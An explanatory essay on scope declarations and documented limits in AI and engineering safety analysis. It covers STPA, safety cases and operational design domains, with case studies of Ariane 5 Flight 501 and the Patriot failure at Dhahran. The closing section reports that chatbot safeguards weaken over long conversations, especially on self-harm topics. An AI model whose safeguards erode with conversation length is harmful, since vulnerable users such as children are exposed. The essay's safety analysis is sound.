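# Declared scope and documented limits in the safety analysis of AI systems

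## What a scope declaration is and how safety analysis uses it

A scope declaration is a written statement of what a system is for, where it begins and ends, the conditions it needs in order to work, its known limits, and what its makers assumed when they judged it safe. Few makers issue a document under that name. The contents are usually spread across several documents, such as the instructions for use, a technical specification, a contract, the opening pages of a safety report or, for an AI model, the "system card" that its developer publishes at release. Safety engineers need this information because they cannot judge whether a system is safe without first specifying what people will do with it and where.

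Suppose a company sells a phone app that identifies loose tablets. Patients often arrive in hospital with unlabelled pills in a bag. A pharmacist photographs each one, and an image-recognition model in the app returns the name and strength of the drug. The company's declaration might run like this:

| Part | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To suggest the name and strength of a loose tablet, as an aid to identification |
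| Users | Hospital pharmacists and pharmacy technicians who have taken a one-hour course |
| System boundary | The app, the image model and the drug database are the system; the phone, the pharmacist and the hospital's records are its environment |
| Operating conditions | One whole tablet on a white tray, in indoor light of at least 300 lux; only tablets on sale in the UK |
| Known limits | Unreliable on worn imprints; no use on broken tablets or capsules |
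| Assumptions | The pharmacist checks each suggestion against a reference book before anyone gives the drug; the hospital installs database updates every month |
| Validity conditions | Version 2.3, in UK hospitals, until the end of 2027 or the next change to the model |

A documented limit is a stated condition beyond which the maker either did not design the system to work safely or has not shown that it does. For example, the company never trained its model on broken tablets, so errors on them are very likely. The second kind of limit applies to a tablet from a Spanish pharmacy, which the model might well handle correctly, though nobody has checked.

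Assumptions are harder to check than operating conditions. The app can measure the light, but it cannot tell whether the pharmacist opened the reference book. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on automated driving, argues that developers cannot foresee every situation a system will meet in an open environment. Developers therefore have to write down their assumptions about that environment, check them, and correct them from field experience for as long as the system is in service.

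Validity conditions are the system version, environment and period for which a safety conclusion holds. They matter more for AI than for most machinery, since a retrained model may classify the same photograph differently. The European Union's AI Act has a related concept, "substantial modification", which *Article 3* defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

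The scope of the analysis, meaning what the assessor examined, is often smaller than the scope of the system described above. Suppose the drug database holds 2,400 tablets and the assessor tried 600 of them, on one model of phone, with pharmacists who knew they were being observed. A report that concludes "safe for use in UK hospitals" then includes 1,800 tablets that the assessor did not try. If the report states both scopes, readers can see what the assessor left out.

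### The steps of a hazard analysis

A hazard is a state or condition of a system that can lead to harm. A hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards, their causes, their consequences and the measures against them. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) is a guide to one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, whose first steps depend heavily on what somebody has declared.

The analyst first identifies the losses that stakeholders would find unacceptable, such as the loss of a life, a vehicle, a mission or sensitive information. The system's declared purpose and users help the analyst identify the stakeholders. For the tablet reader, the losses would include a patient poisoned by the wrong drug, a patient who goes without the right one, and perhaps a leak of medical data. The analyst may decide to leave out the data leak, but the handbook advises documenting any such exclusion.

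The analyst next chooses the system boundary, which separates the system from its environment. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts over which the designers have some control. In their example of a nuclear plant, engineers can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind, and perhaps not the location of the nearest city. The tablet company has put the pharmacist outside the boundary, so the pharmacist's check becomes an assumption. If the pharmacist were inside, the analyst would have to ask how the check could fail, for instance at the end of a long shift, after two hundred correct suggestions in a row. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends considering the entire system around an AI component before applying hazard analysis to the component itself.

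The analyst can now name the hazards, which the *STPA Handbook* defines as system states that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of environmental conditions. An example is "The app presents the wrong drug as a confident match." "The model misreads the imprint" is a cause of that hazard, and analysts who list causes this early tend to overlook other routes to the same hazard. An analyst who takes "worst-case" to mean the worst case within the declared operating conditions will not consider conditions outside them, such as a dim ward at night.

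To find causes, the analyst draws the system as a set of control loops (who or what gives instructions, and what feedback comes back) and asks how each action could contribute to a loss. Causes include wrong feedback, poor requirements, design errors, broken components and safe instructions that nobody follows. The analyst treats each known limit in the declaration as a scenario, and creates further scenarios by supposing that each declared assumption is false, for example that the pharmacist does not check or that the hospital skips the March update.

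Analysts next assess severity and likelihood. The handbook lets them rank results by the losses those results could lead to. The AI Act also brings in likelihood, since it defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That probability is a rate over some population of uses, which the declared purpose, users and conditions determine. For example, a rate of one wrong name in 10,000 photographs is hard to interpret without knowing whose photographs they are.

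Finally, the analyst turns hazards into safety requirements, often by stating the opposite. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes a requirement that aircraft must maintain minimum separation, with a second requirement for detecting and handling violations. For the tablet reader, a requirement might be that the app shows no name when it cannot match the imprint. If the engineers find no workable measure against a hazard, they add the hazard to the declaration as a new limit.

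Adelard found that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, which, along with their opaque decision-making, makes hazard analysis very difficult. Nobody at the tablet company wrote a rule for scratched tablets; the model learned from examples. The declaration therefore has to settle much of what a specification once would have. For a general-purpose model, which its developer offers for many tasks rather than one defined use, even the "purpose" row of the table is nearly blank.

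### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the UK defence standard's definition, which ties "acceptably safe" to a particular application and operating environment.

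Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The reference for it is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British body. Its worked example is a fictional industrial press, and the four parts are easy to pick out:

- The claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate within one named plant.
- The context consists of references to the documents that describe the press, its operation and the plant.
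- The argument has two strands: that the makers have dealt with every operating hazard they identified, such as an operator's hands caught by the plunger, and that the press complies with the applicable standards and regulations.
- The evidence includes an inspection report, which supports the claim that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts.

Context attached to a claim applies to everything beneath it, and SCSC states that no claim has "universal validity". If the press is moved to a plant where the night crew takes the cage off for cleaning, the claim may be false, even though the machine is identical and the inspection report was accurate when the inspector signed it. Similarly, "the app names the right drug in 999 photographs out of 1,000" could be true across most of the UK but false in a hospital beside an international airport, where many patients carry foreign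 tablets.

The notation also has a symbol for an assumption, a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. One of the standard's examples is the assumption that the list of credible hazards is complete. This is a large assumption, but stating it lets a reviewer see and challenge it.

When the evidence is too thin for a claim and a search for more fails, the standard recommends weakening the claim or bounding it more tightly, then revisiting every claim higher in the diagram that relied on it. If the company has tested only 600 tablets and cannot test the rest, the honest course is to limit the declaration to those 600.

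None of this makes an argument true. SCSC states that the notation only documents what its author asserts. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge critics who point to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. They write that, in practice, industries adopt them on face validity.

### Harm inside and outside the domain

For automated vehicles, the declared operating conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, traffic and type of road. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle for use only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25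 mph. Engineers have since applied the term to ships, trains and farm robots.

The boundary of an operational design domain (ODD) is not always sharp. SAE International describes a highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. It can handle a short faded stretch by following the car ahead or a digital map, and it prompts the human to take over only if the stretch is longer. An ODD also describes the conditions a system is designed for, which can be much broader than those in which the company has tested it, so an ODD alone is not evidence of safety.

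Every use of a system falls either inside its declared domain or outside it, and the overall chance of harm is the sum of the two contributions:

P(harm) = P(inside) · P(harm | inside) + P(outside) · P(harm | outside)

P(harm | inside) means the probability of harm given that the use falls inside the domain. Suppose 98% of the tablet reader's photographs meet the declared conditions, and one in 100,000 of those leads to patient harm. The other 2% show half-tablets or foreign pills, or were taken in dim wards, and one in 1,000 of those leads to harm.

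- Inside: 0.98 × 1/100,000 = 0.98 per 100,000 uses
- Outside: 0.02 × 1/1,000 = 2.00 per 100,000 uses
- Total: 2.98 per 100,000 uses

Two thirds of the harm comes from the 2% of uses that fall outside the declared domain. An analyst who keeps to that domain will report a rate of 1 per 100,000, which is correct for the domain but about a third of the rate patients face. Counting the outside uses also changes the priorities. If the company made its model ten times safer inside the domain, the overall rate would fall only to about 2.10 per 100,000. Halving the share of outside uses would bring it down to 1.99 with no improvement to the model. At these rates, outside uses cause most of the harm once they exceed about 1% of all uses.

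The inputs to this simple calculation are hard to estimate. Testers spend most of their time inside the domain, so P(harm | outside) is usually a guess, and "outside" covers cases as different as a slightly dark photograph and half a capsule. The company can estimate P(outside) from its logs only for conditions that software can recognise. For those conditions, it can also add a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the system is still within its declared conditions. For example, a monitor that rejects dark photographs turns some outside uses into refusals.

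Harm from use outside the declared scope counts towards the risk total even when the user is at fault, and the law does not fully excuse the maker either. Intended use is the purpose, users and setting for which the maker offers a product, and the AI Act calls it "intended purpose". Foreseeable misuse is use outside the declared scope that the maker could reasonably expect, and the European Commission text covers both human behaviour and interaction with other systems. For a system that identifies pills from photographs, an obvious example is a night nurse who photographs half a tablet by torchlight. A teenager who photographs a pill from a party is probably another.

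Makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk will have to put much of this in writing. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires instructions that cover a system's intended purpose, capabilities and performance limitations. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

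### What an auditor can check

An auditor can compare a scope declaration with the test records, condition by condition. The tablet company declares that its app works down to 300 lux, and the records show that it gave correct results on all thirty photographs taken near that level. Those results cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 10%, because when n independent trials produce no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. The check works only if the condition is specific enough to test, which is why "300 lux" is more useful to an auditor than "good lighting".

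The auditor can also compare the declaration with actual use by checking logs and complaints and spending a few days on the wards. The auditor might find that a fifth of the users are nurses who never took the course. Even if the app performs exactly as it did in the tests, the safety conclusion depended on users being trained, so somebody has to redo that part of the analysis or restrict access.

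The AI Act's definition of intended purpose includes what a provider specifies in promotional and sales materials, as well as in the instructions and technical documentation. Suppose the company's website promises to "identify any pill in seconds", while page 14 of the manual rules out capsules. An auditor working under that definition has good grounds to treat capsules as part of what the company is offering and to ask for the test results. The company can then produce the results or change the website.

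## Ariane 5 Flight 501: a software limit missing from the specification

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 flew for the first time, from Kourou in French Guiana, carrying four scientific satellites. Less than 40 seconds into the launch sequence it swerved, broke up and exploded. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at about $370 million and a year's delay. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed an independent inquiry board. Within about five weeks, the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), had traced the accident to a single number that was too large for the format in which the software tried to store it.

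### The overflow

The number came from the inertial reference system, a unit of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The system calculates the rocket's attitude and velocity and sends them to the main computer, which steers the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Engineers had taken the design, and nearly all of the software, from Ariane 4.

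One part of that software, the alignment function, finds the direction of gravity and of north before launch. Its results are meaningful only while the rocket stands still, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a late hold in the countdown would not force the ground crew to repeat an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. The crew used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software.

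| Seconds from main engine ignition command | Event on Flight 501 |
|---|---|
| −3 | Flight mode starts, and the alignment function has 50 seconds left to run |
| +7.5 | Lift-off |
| +36.7 | The standby unit shuts down, and the active unit follows within a tenth of a second |
| +39 | The rocket breaks up |
| +47 | The alignment function would have stopped |

While it ran, the alignment function calculated a "horizontal bias", an indicator of alignment precision that depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The software held this value as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers in this range:

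−2¹⁵ = −32,768 ≤ n ≤ 32,767 = 2¹⁵ − 1

The line of code reproduced in Miné's lecture slides, *Introduction* (2012), first divides the bias by a scaling constant u, so the integer's values are not in metres per second. The largest bias the integer could hold was 32,767 × u. The board's report gives neither u nor the velocity at which the conversion failed.

It does state that Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, which could not reach the limit in its first 40 seconds of flight. Suppose, as an invented example, that the bias grew in proportion to velocity and peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4. The limit would be more than three times that peak, and a reasonable engineer might be content with the margin. On Ariane 5, the same function would have headed for 50,000, which is over the limit.

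When the actual value exceeded the limit, the conversion raised an exception (a signal that an operation has failed) and both units stopped. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their extremes to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel and broke up.

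### How the limit dropped out of view

The engineers knew that conversions of this kind could fail, but they could not protect them all because the unit's computer had a maximum workload target of 80%. They analysed every operation that might raise an exception, found seven variables at risk, and added protection to four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

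In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) call the analysis right for Ariane 4 and wrong only for Ariane 5. The Inquiry Board, however, found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables, and concluded that nobody had fully understood what values the bias might take after lift-off. The engineers' conclusion was true for Ariane 4, but they had too little evidence for it and did not state that it applied only to Ariane 4's trajectory.

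Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the decision, but the inquiry found no direct justification for it in the source code, and the project's documentation was so large that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements and specification for the inertial unit. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 needed, but nobody tested it under the conditions of an Ariane 5 countdown and flight.

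### The missing declaration

The specification described the unit's purpose, which was the same on both rockets, but omitted what the board called "operational restrictions that emerge from the chosen implementation". Such limits come from implementation decisions, like how many bits to use for a number, and a reader cannot infer them from the purpose. (The clock error in the Patriot air-defence system had a similar origin.) The board wrote that a "declaration of limitation" should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that one would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

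A usable declaration might have read: "The alignment function is valid only on the ground. If it runs in flight, horizontal velocity must stay below V until the function stops. If velocity exceeds V, both units shut down. This declaration is based on the Ariane 4 trajectory."

The inquiry's claim about declaring the limit appears in its analysis, not in its formal findings, as Eachus (2003) pointed out in the forum post *Re: Ariane5 FAQ* when another participant cited the findings as proof. It is unclear whether anyone would have acted on the declaration, and the report does not work through who would have read it. The best test of the idea comes from a dispute over a similar proposal. Jézéquel and Meyer wanted programmers to write each such limit into the code as a precondition, a condition that an input must satisfy, and thought this would "probably" have prevented the crash. Meyer also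 designed Eiffel, the programming language they recommended for this. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replied that five things would all have had to go right.

Someone would first have had to write the limit down correctly. Garlington doubted that engineers who thought an overflow improbable would have done so. That objection is weaker if the declaration is mandatory, because the team already had a list of seven variables and would only have had to copy out the three it left unprotected. Writing the limit correctly is harder. Garlington noticed that the sample precondition Jézéquel and Meyer published set no lower bound and took an integer as its input, although the failure occurred in converting a floating-point number to an integer.

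Reviewers with the right expertise would then have had to open the right document and pick this limit out from many others. A page of plain prose in the specification has an advantage over a line of code here, since in Garlington's experience senior system architects prefer to read English. A list of three unprotected variables is also short enough to check, whereas the project's reviews handled thousands of potential problems.

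The last requirement was the flight data, and the counterfactual is weakest here. The supplier's engineers knew the code but did not have Ariane 5's trajectory in their specification. The prime contractor had the trajectory but had taken part in the decision to leave it out, so its reviewers may not have wanted to reopen the matter. The check required calculating the bias over the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 5 flight and comparing the result with 32,767 × u. If the declaration had stated the limit as a velocity, the contractor could have quickly compared it with a curve it already had. If the declaration had given only "16-bit integer", everyone could easily have read it and moved on. The board's claim therefore looks reasonable if the limit was declared in the trajectory's own units and a named person was responsible for the comparison, but too strong if only the data type was noted.

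Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, argued that the customer or a flight engineer should have supplied the range of horizontal velocity for Ariane 5 before anyone decided how much memory the bias needed. In his view, the range is a matter of physics, and no programmer could have been expected to guess it.

*Ariane-5*, an ESA article by de Dalmau and Gigou on the preparations for the second flight, describes ESA's plan to register every "flight-domain limitation" of the software before new qualification reviews. The plan also called for better information from equipment makers about how their units behave and fail, and from the system's designers about how the equipment would be used in flight. The prime contractor formally became the "Software Architect", with the power to approve specifications for software embedded in equipment.

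### Other explanations

Besides the missing documentation, the Inquiry Board criticised the decision to stop the processor, which it said "finally proved fatal". The specification required a shutdown after any exception. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup can take over, but it doesn't help when both units share a design error. The programme's engineers had concentrated on random failures and treated software as correct until shown to be at fault. The board suggested that the units could instead have kept sending their best estimates of attitude. Both computers were working, and they shut down because of an error in calculating an alignment result that had no use after lift-off. For the next flight, ESA switched the alignment function off at lift-off and removed the in-flight shutdown.

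Testing could also have exposed the missing limit. A simulation facility ran many complete flights in closed loop, with the simulated rocket and the computer responding to each other. Much of the equipment was real, but software models replaced the two inertial units. The project had originally planned to include the real units and feed them artificial sensor signals, but dropped that plan in 1992. Its reasons were that the units were considered already qualified, that the test signals were not precise enough, that only a model could simulate failures, and that the units worked in 1-millisecond steps and the facility in 6-millisecond steps. The inquiry board accepted these points as technically valid but thought it risky to treat the units as proven by their own qualification tests or by their use on Ariane 4.

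Testing the inertial software on Ariane 5's trajectory would probably have done more to prevent the failure than declaring the limit. The facility already simulated that trajectory, and nobody would have had to suspect the horizontal bias in advance. When investigators later ran the software with the actual flight data, they reproduced the failure. But a test covers only the trajectories that someone tries, whereas mission planners can check a stated limit against a trajectory they draw up five years later.

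The project's reviewers also failed to analyse the software's limits fully or to notice that the tests could not expose them, which the board counted as a contributory factor. Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, reported that programmers blamed programming, designers blamed design and testers blamed testing. Nuseibeh judged all these diagnoses valid and added poor risk management. The engineers' decision to leave the variable unprotected was right when they made it, but it became wrong when the requirements changed and nobody reconsidered it.

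### Reusing a component in a new setting

A record of successful use is evidence that a component works under the conditions in which it was used. Ariane 4's trajectory kept the bias within range on every flight without anyone having to enforce the limit, so those flights could not show what would happen on a faster rocket. An engineer who reuses a component has to identify which conditions the old setting happened to guarantee and check each one against data from the new setting.

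Trained models have implementation limits of the same sort. Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and turns them into numbers. According to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), developers who adapt a model usually keep its tokenizer by default and rarely test or document whether it suits the new language or field. A tokenizer built around English can break specialist terms, or words in other languages, into many fragments. The extra fragments waste computation and reduce how much text the model can process at once, and performance often falls. A hospital would not learn of this limit from a declaration that the model "summarises clinical notes".

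Some mismatches are easy to notice. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) counted 178 challenges that developers met in using pre-trained models, of which 93 concerned input and output, commonly data of the wrong type or shape. Other mismatches are much harder to notice than Ariane's shutdown. *KinyaMed* (2026), a study of clinical text in a language with little training data, describes what happens when somebody copies a model without its tokenizer. The software loads a vocabulary of five tokens without raising an error. The model then gives the same default answer it would give with no information about the patient, with well-formed probabilities, so the service appears to the clinic to be working. A start-up check that compares the vocabulary with its declared size would catch the fault, but a written limit alone would not be enough.

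The documents that accompany reusable models often leave such limits out. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, on the sharing site Hugging Face. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, among the site's 500 most-downloaded models, safety sections often give general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the failures observed or the test conditions. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a tool to turn public information on 97,940 models into structured records and found that the fields for limitations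 were sparsely filled or missing. Some developers may have stated limits in prose that the tool missed, but the difficulty of finding a limit was also part of the problem with Ariane.

A better declaration for a reused language model would include a quantity that the new user can measure. For example, the developer could state that the tokenizer produced 1.4 tokens per word on the test notes, and that nobody has tested the model on text above 2 tokens per word. A hospital could then run the tokenizer on a thousand of its own notes before deciding whether the developer's test results apply to them.

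## The Patriot at Dhahran: a time limit stated without a number

The Ariane 5 specification omitted the software's limit. Users of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, apparently were warned of a software limit during the Gulf War of 1991, but the warning contained no number. Four days later, on 25 February, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reconstructed the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

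The battery was working far outside the conditions its designers had in mind:

| | Original design | Dhahran, 25 February 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Mobile, to avoid detection | Fixed, to defend an air base |
| Continuous running | A few hours at one location | More than 100 hours |
| Target | Aircraft and cruise missiles at up to about Mach 2 (1,500 mph) | A Scud at about Mach 5 (3,750 mph) |

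Engineers had already revised the assumption about targets. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016) reports that the Army flight-tested upgrades against ballistic missiles in 1986 and 1987. Nobody seems to have revised the assumption about running time. *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) points out that GAO did not say whether the system's requirements limited running time at all. "A few hours" may have been only an informal expectation about how crews would use the system.

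### The clock error

When the Patriot's radar detects an object that could be a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time to predict where it will be next. The system then processes only the radar echoes from a window around that position, called the "range gate". If the object appears in the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. Otherwise, the system treats the first detection as a false alarm.

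The computer's clock counted tenths of a second since start-up, as a whole number. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form:

0.1 = 0.0001100110011001100110011…₂

The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the software had to cut the number off. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). Each tick of the clock therefore came out short by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.0000000954 seconds, and the shortfall accumulated:

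- After 8 hours: 288,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.0275 seconds
- After 100 hours: 3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

A Scud travels several hundred metres in a third of a second. GAO converted the timing error into the number of metres by which the range gate shifted. It also reported that the gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours, and the last column below extends that figure in proportion to time.

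| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

At a shift of 50%, the target is at the edge of the gate and the Patriot no longer tracks it. The battery at Dhahran was at about five times that. (The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than Mach 5. At GAO's figure of 3,750 mph the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

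The shift is also proportional to the target's speed. Against an aircraft at Mach 2, the gate would have taken about 50 hours to shift as far as it did in 20 hours against a Scud. The safe running time therefore depended on the type of target.

### Corrected and uncorrected times

Skeel, a computer scientist, noticed that the rounding error alone could not explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since start-up. If both clock readings are too low by the same tiny fraction, nearly all of the error cancels when the software subtracts one from the other. For two pulses a second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about two millimetres.

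Skeel found the answer through further inquiries. When the Army brought Patriots to the Gulf, engineers modified the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one change added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed this subroutine in about half a dozen places, but the engineers did not insert it in all of them. As a result, the software subtracted an uncorrected time from a corrected one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result. After 100 hours, the calculated interval between two pulses was 0.3433 seconds too long.

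If that account is right, the limit on running time was a side effect of an incomplete repair. The older software was equally inaccurate everywhere and might have tracked a target well after 100 hours, so a declaration written for it would not have included the limit. Engineers modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and a conclusion about safe running time for one version did not necessarily hold for the next.

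The designers could also have avoided the limit. Ladkin, following a question from Martyn Thomas, argues that time since start-up was the wrong quantity for this calculation. A clock that restarted with each radar scan, for example, would never have accumulated enough error to matter, even with the crude approximation of 0.1.

### The warning to users

| February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives Israeli data showing a 20% shift after 8 hours |
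| 16 | The office releases software that compensates for the error |
| 21 | The office sends users a message about "very long run times" |
| 24 | The new software reaches Riyadh |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 | The new software reaches Dhahran |

The data came from Israel because Israeli commanders attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared these might shut the system down unexpectedly. The Project Office confirmed the loss of accuracy and corrected the software within five days, but its officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. They did not use the data to work out when the Patriot would stop tracking altogether. This would have taken only a short calculation, since 20% in 8 hours is 2.5% an hour, which reaches 50% after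 20 hours.

The message of 21 February warned that very long run times could shift the range gate and leave the target "offset", and said that a software change was coming. It did not specify how many hours counted as very long. Officials later told GAO that they had assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance.

Sources disagree about whether the Army sent the message. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), a report on internal Army documents, stated that the Army sent operators no alert bulletins because its technicians considered the problem minor. A message probably did go out, since GAO's later account drew on interviews with the Project Office, but GAO did not establish whether the crew at Dhahran read it. In both accounts, nobody gave the operators a figure.

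The Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* puts the strike at 8:32 in the evening. If the battery had then been running for more than 100 hours, its crew had started it no later than the afternoon of 21 February, the day of the message. By about midday on the 22nd, the battery had been running for 20 hours. At any time in the next three days, switching the system off and on would have fixed the problem, because a restart sets the clock back to zero. It takes 60 to 90 seconds.

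### A limit that a crew could follow

Even if the crew read the message, "very long" was open to interpretation. Officials who pictured a mobile battery that moved every few hours considered 8 hours long, but a crew guarding an air base around the clock might have taken the phrase to mean more than a week. The word "offset" suggests a loss of accuracy, but the actual consequence was that the battery would not fire. The message also gave the crew nothing to do except wait for the software. Few crews would switch off an air-defence system during a missile campaign because of a vague warning. Their screens would not have shown them the problem either. Saǧlam writes that the operators were expecting the Scud, because another unit had tracked it on its way to Dhahran, but saw no sign of it.

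The Project Office had enough information by 11 February to send this instead:

> Restart the weapons control computer at least every 8 hours, because after about 20 hours of continuous running the radar will search in the wrong place and the battery will not fire at a Scud.

Restarting every eight hours would have left a 12-hour margin before tracking fails, and eight hours was the running time for which the office had a measurement. Three restarts a day would have put the battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes, or 0.3% of the time. Saǧlam proposes a forced restart after 15 hours, with two hours' notice so that the crew can choose a quieter moment, and a shorter interval if tests show that smaller shifts also harm tracking. The computer was already counting the time since start-up, so it could have displayed the warning. Crews would have needed to coordinate their restarts,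 because the only other Patriot battery in range was out of action on the evening of the strike and a restart at the wrong moment would have left the area with no defence.

A limit is known once someone responsible for the system has the facts. The Project Office had them on 11 February, although it never calculated the limit from them. A limit is communicated once it reaches the people who run the system, which happened on 21 February at the earliest. Users can follow a limit only if they can measure how close they are to it and know both the value at which to act and what to do. The crew at Dhahran could have timed how long the system had been running with a wristwatch, but it had neither a number of hours at which to act nor an instruction to follow.

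The better sentence would probably have let the battery track the Scud and fire, but the Patriot might still have missed, and the 28 soldiers might still have died. Saǧlam cites a separate GAO review that found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of the Patriot's engagements in the war. The battery had no data recorder, and Army investigators concluded that nobody would ever know for certain why it did not fire, though they considered the software error the most likely reason.

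### Running-time limits on aircraft

Aviation regulators have since responded to similar faults by setting numerical time limits. In the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported that a Boeing 787 could lose all alternating-current power after being powered continuously for 248 days, because a software counter in the generator control units would overflow. If all four main units had started at the same time, they would fail at the same time, in any phase of flight. The counter was probably a signed 32-bit integer counting hundredths of a second, which overflows after 248.6 days. Boeing had found the fault in laboratory tests. The FAA ordered operators to switch the power off at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 each time.

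The order was legally binding and contained everything the Patriot message lacked, including a margin of more than half the time to failure. The FAA called it an interim measure and replaced it in 2018 with *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, which required installing new software.

European regulators left a smaller margin. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129* (2017) followed cases in which Airbus A350s in service lost communication between some avionics systems. Analysis showed that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power, and the directive requires a reset on the ground at intervals of no more than 149 hours. The instruction is as easy to follow as the one for Boeing's customers, but an operator who uses the whole interval has no margin if the estimate is slightly too high.

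### Long conversations with chatbots

Developers of language models have described a similar limit just as vaguely. In August 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company said that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become "less reliable in long interactions" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*). A parent or school cannot tell from this whether a long interaction means 20 messages or 500.

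Microsoft had earlier set a numerical limit for a similar problem. After finding that "very long chat sessions" could confuse the model behind its Bing search engine, it capped each session at 5 turns and each day at 50, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge*. After each session, the user had to start again with an empty context, much like restarting a machine. The software enforced the limit, so users did not have to count turns. Microsoft supported the figure by noting that most people found their answers within 5 turns. This shows that the cap left most users enough turns, but not at what point the model started to go wrong.

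That point can be roughly measured. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, calculates how much a model's answers worsen with each turn of a conversation. Several of Meta's Llama models declined markedly on family, self-harm, sexual and health topics, while answers to harmless questions mostly held steady. A single maximum length for all conversations would therefore be too strict for homework or too loose for a child in distress. The safe length depends on the topic, much as the Patriot's safe running time depended on the target's speed.

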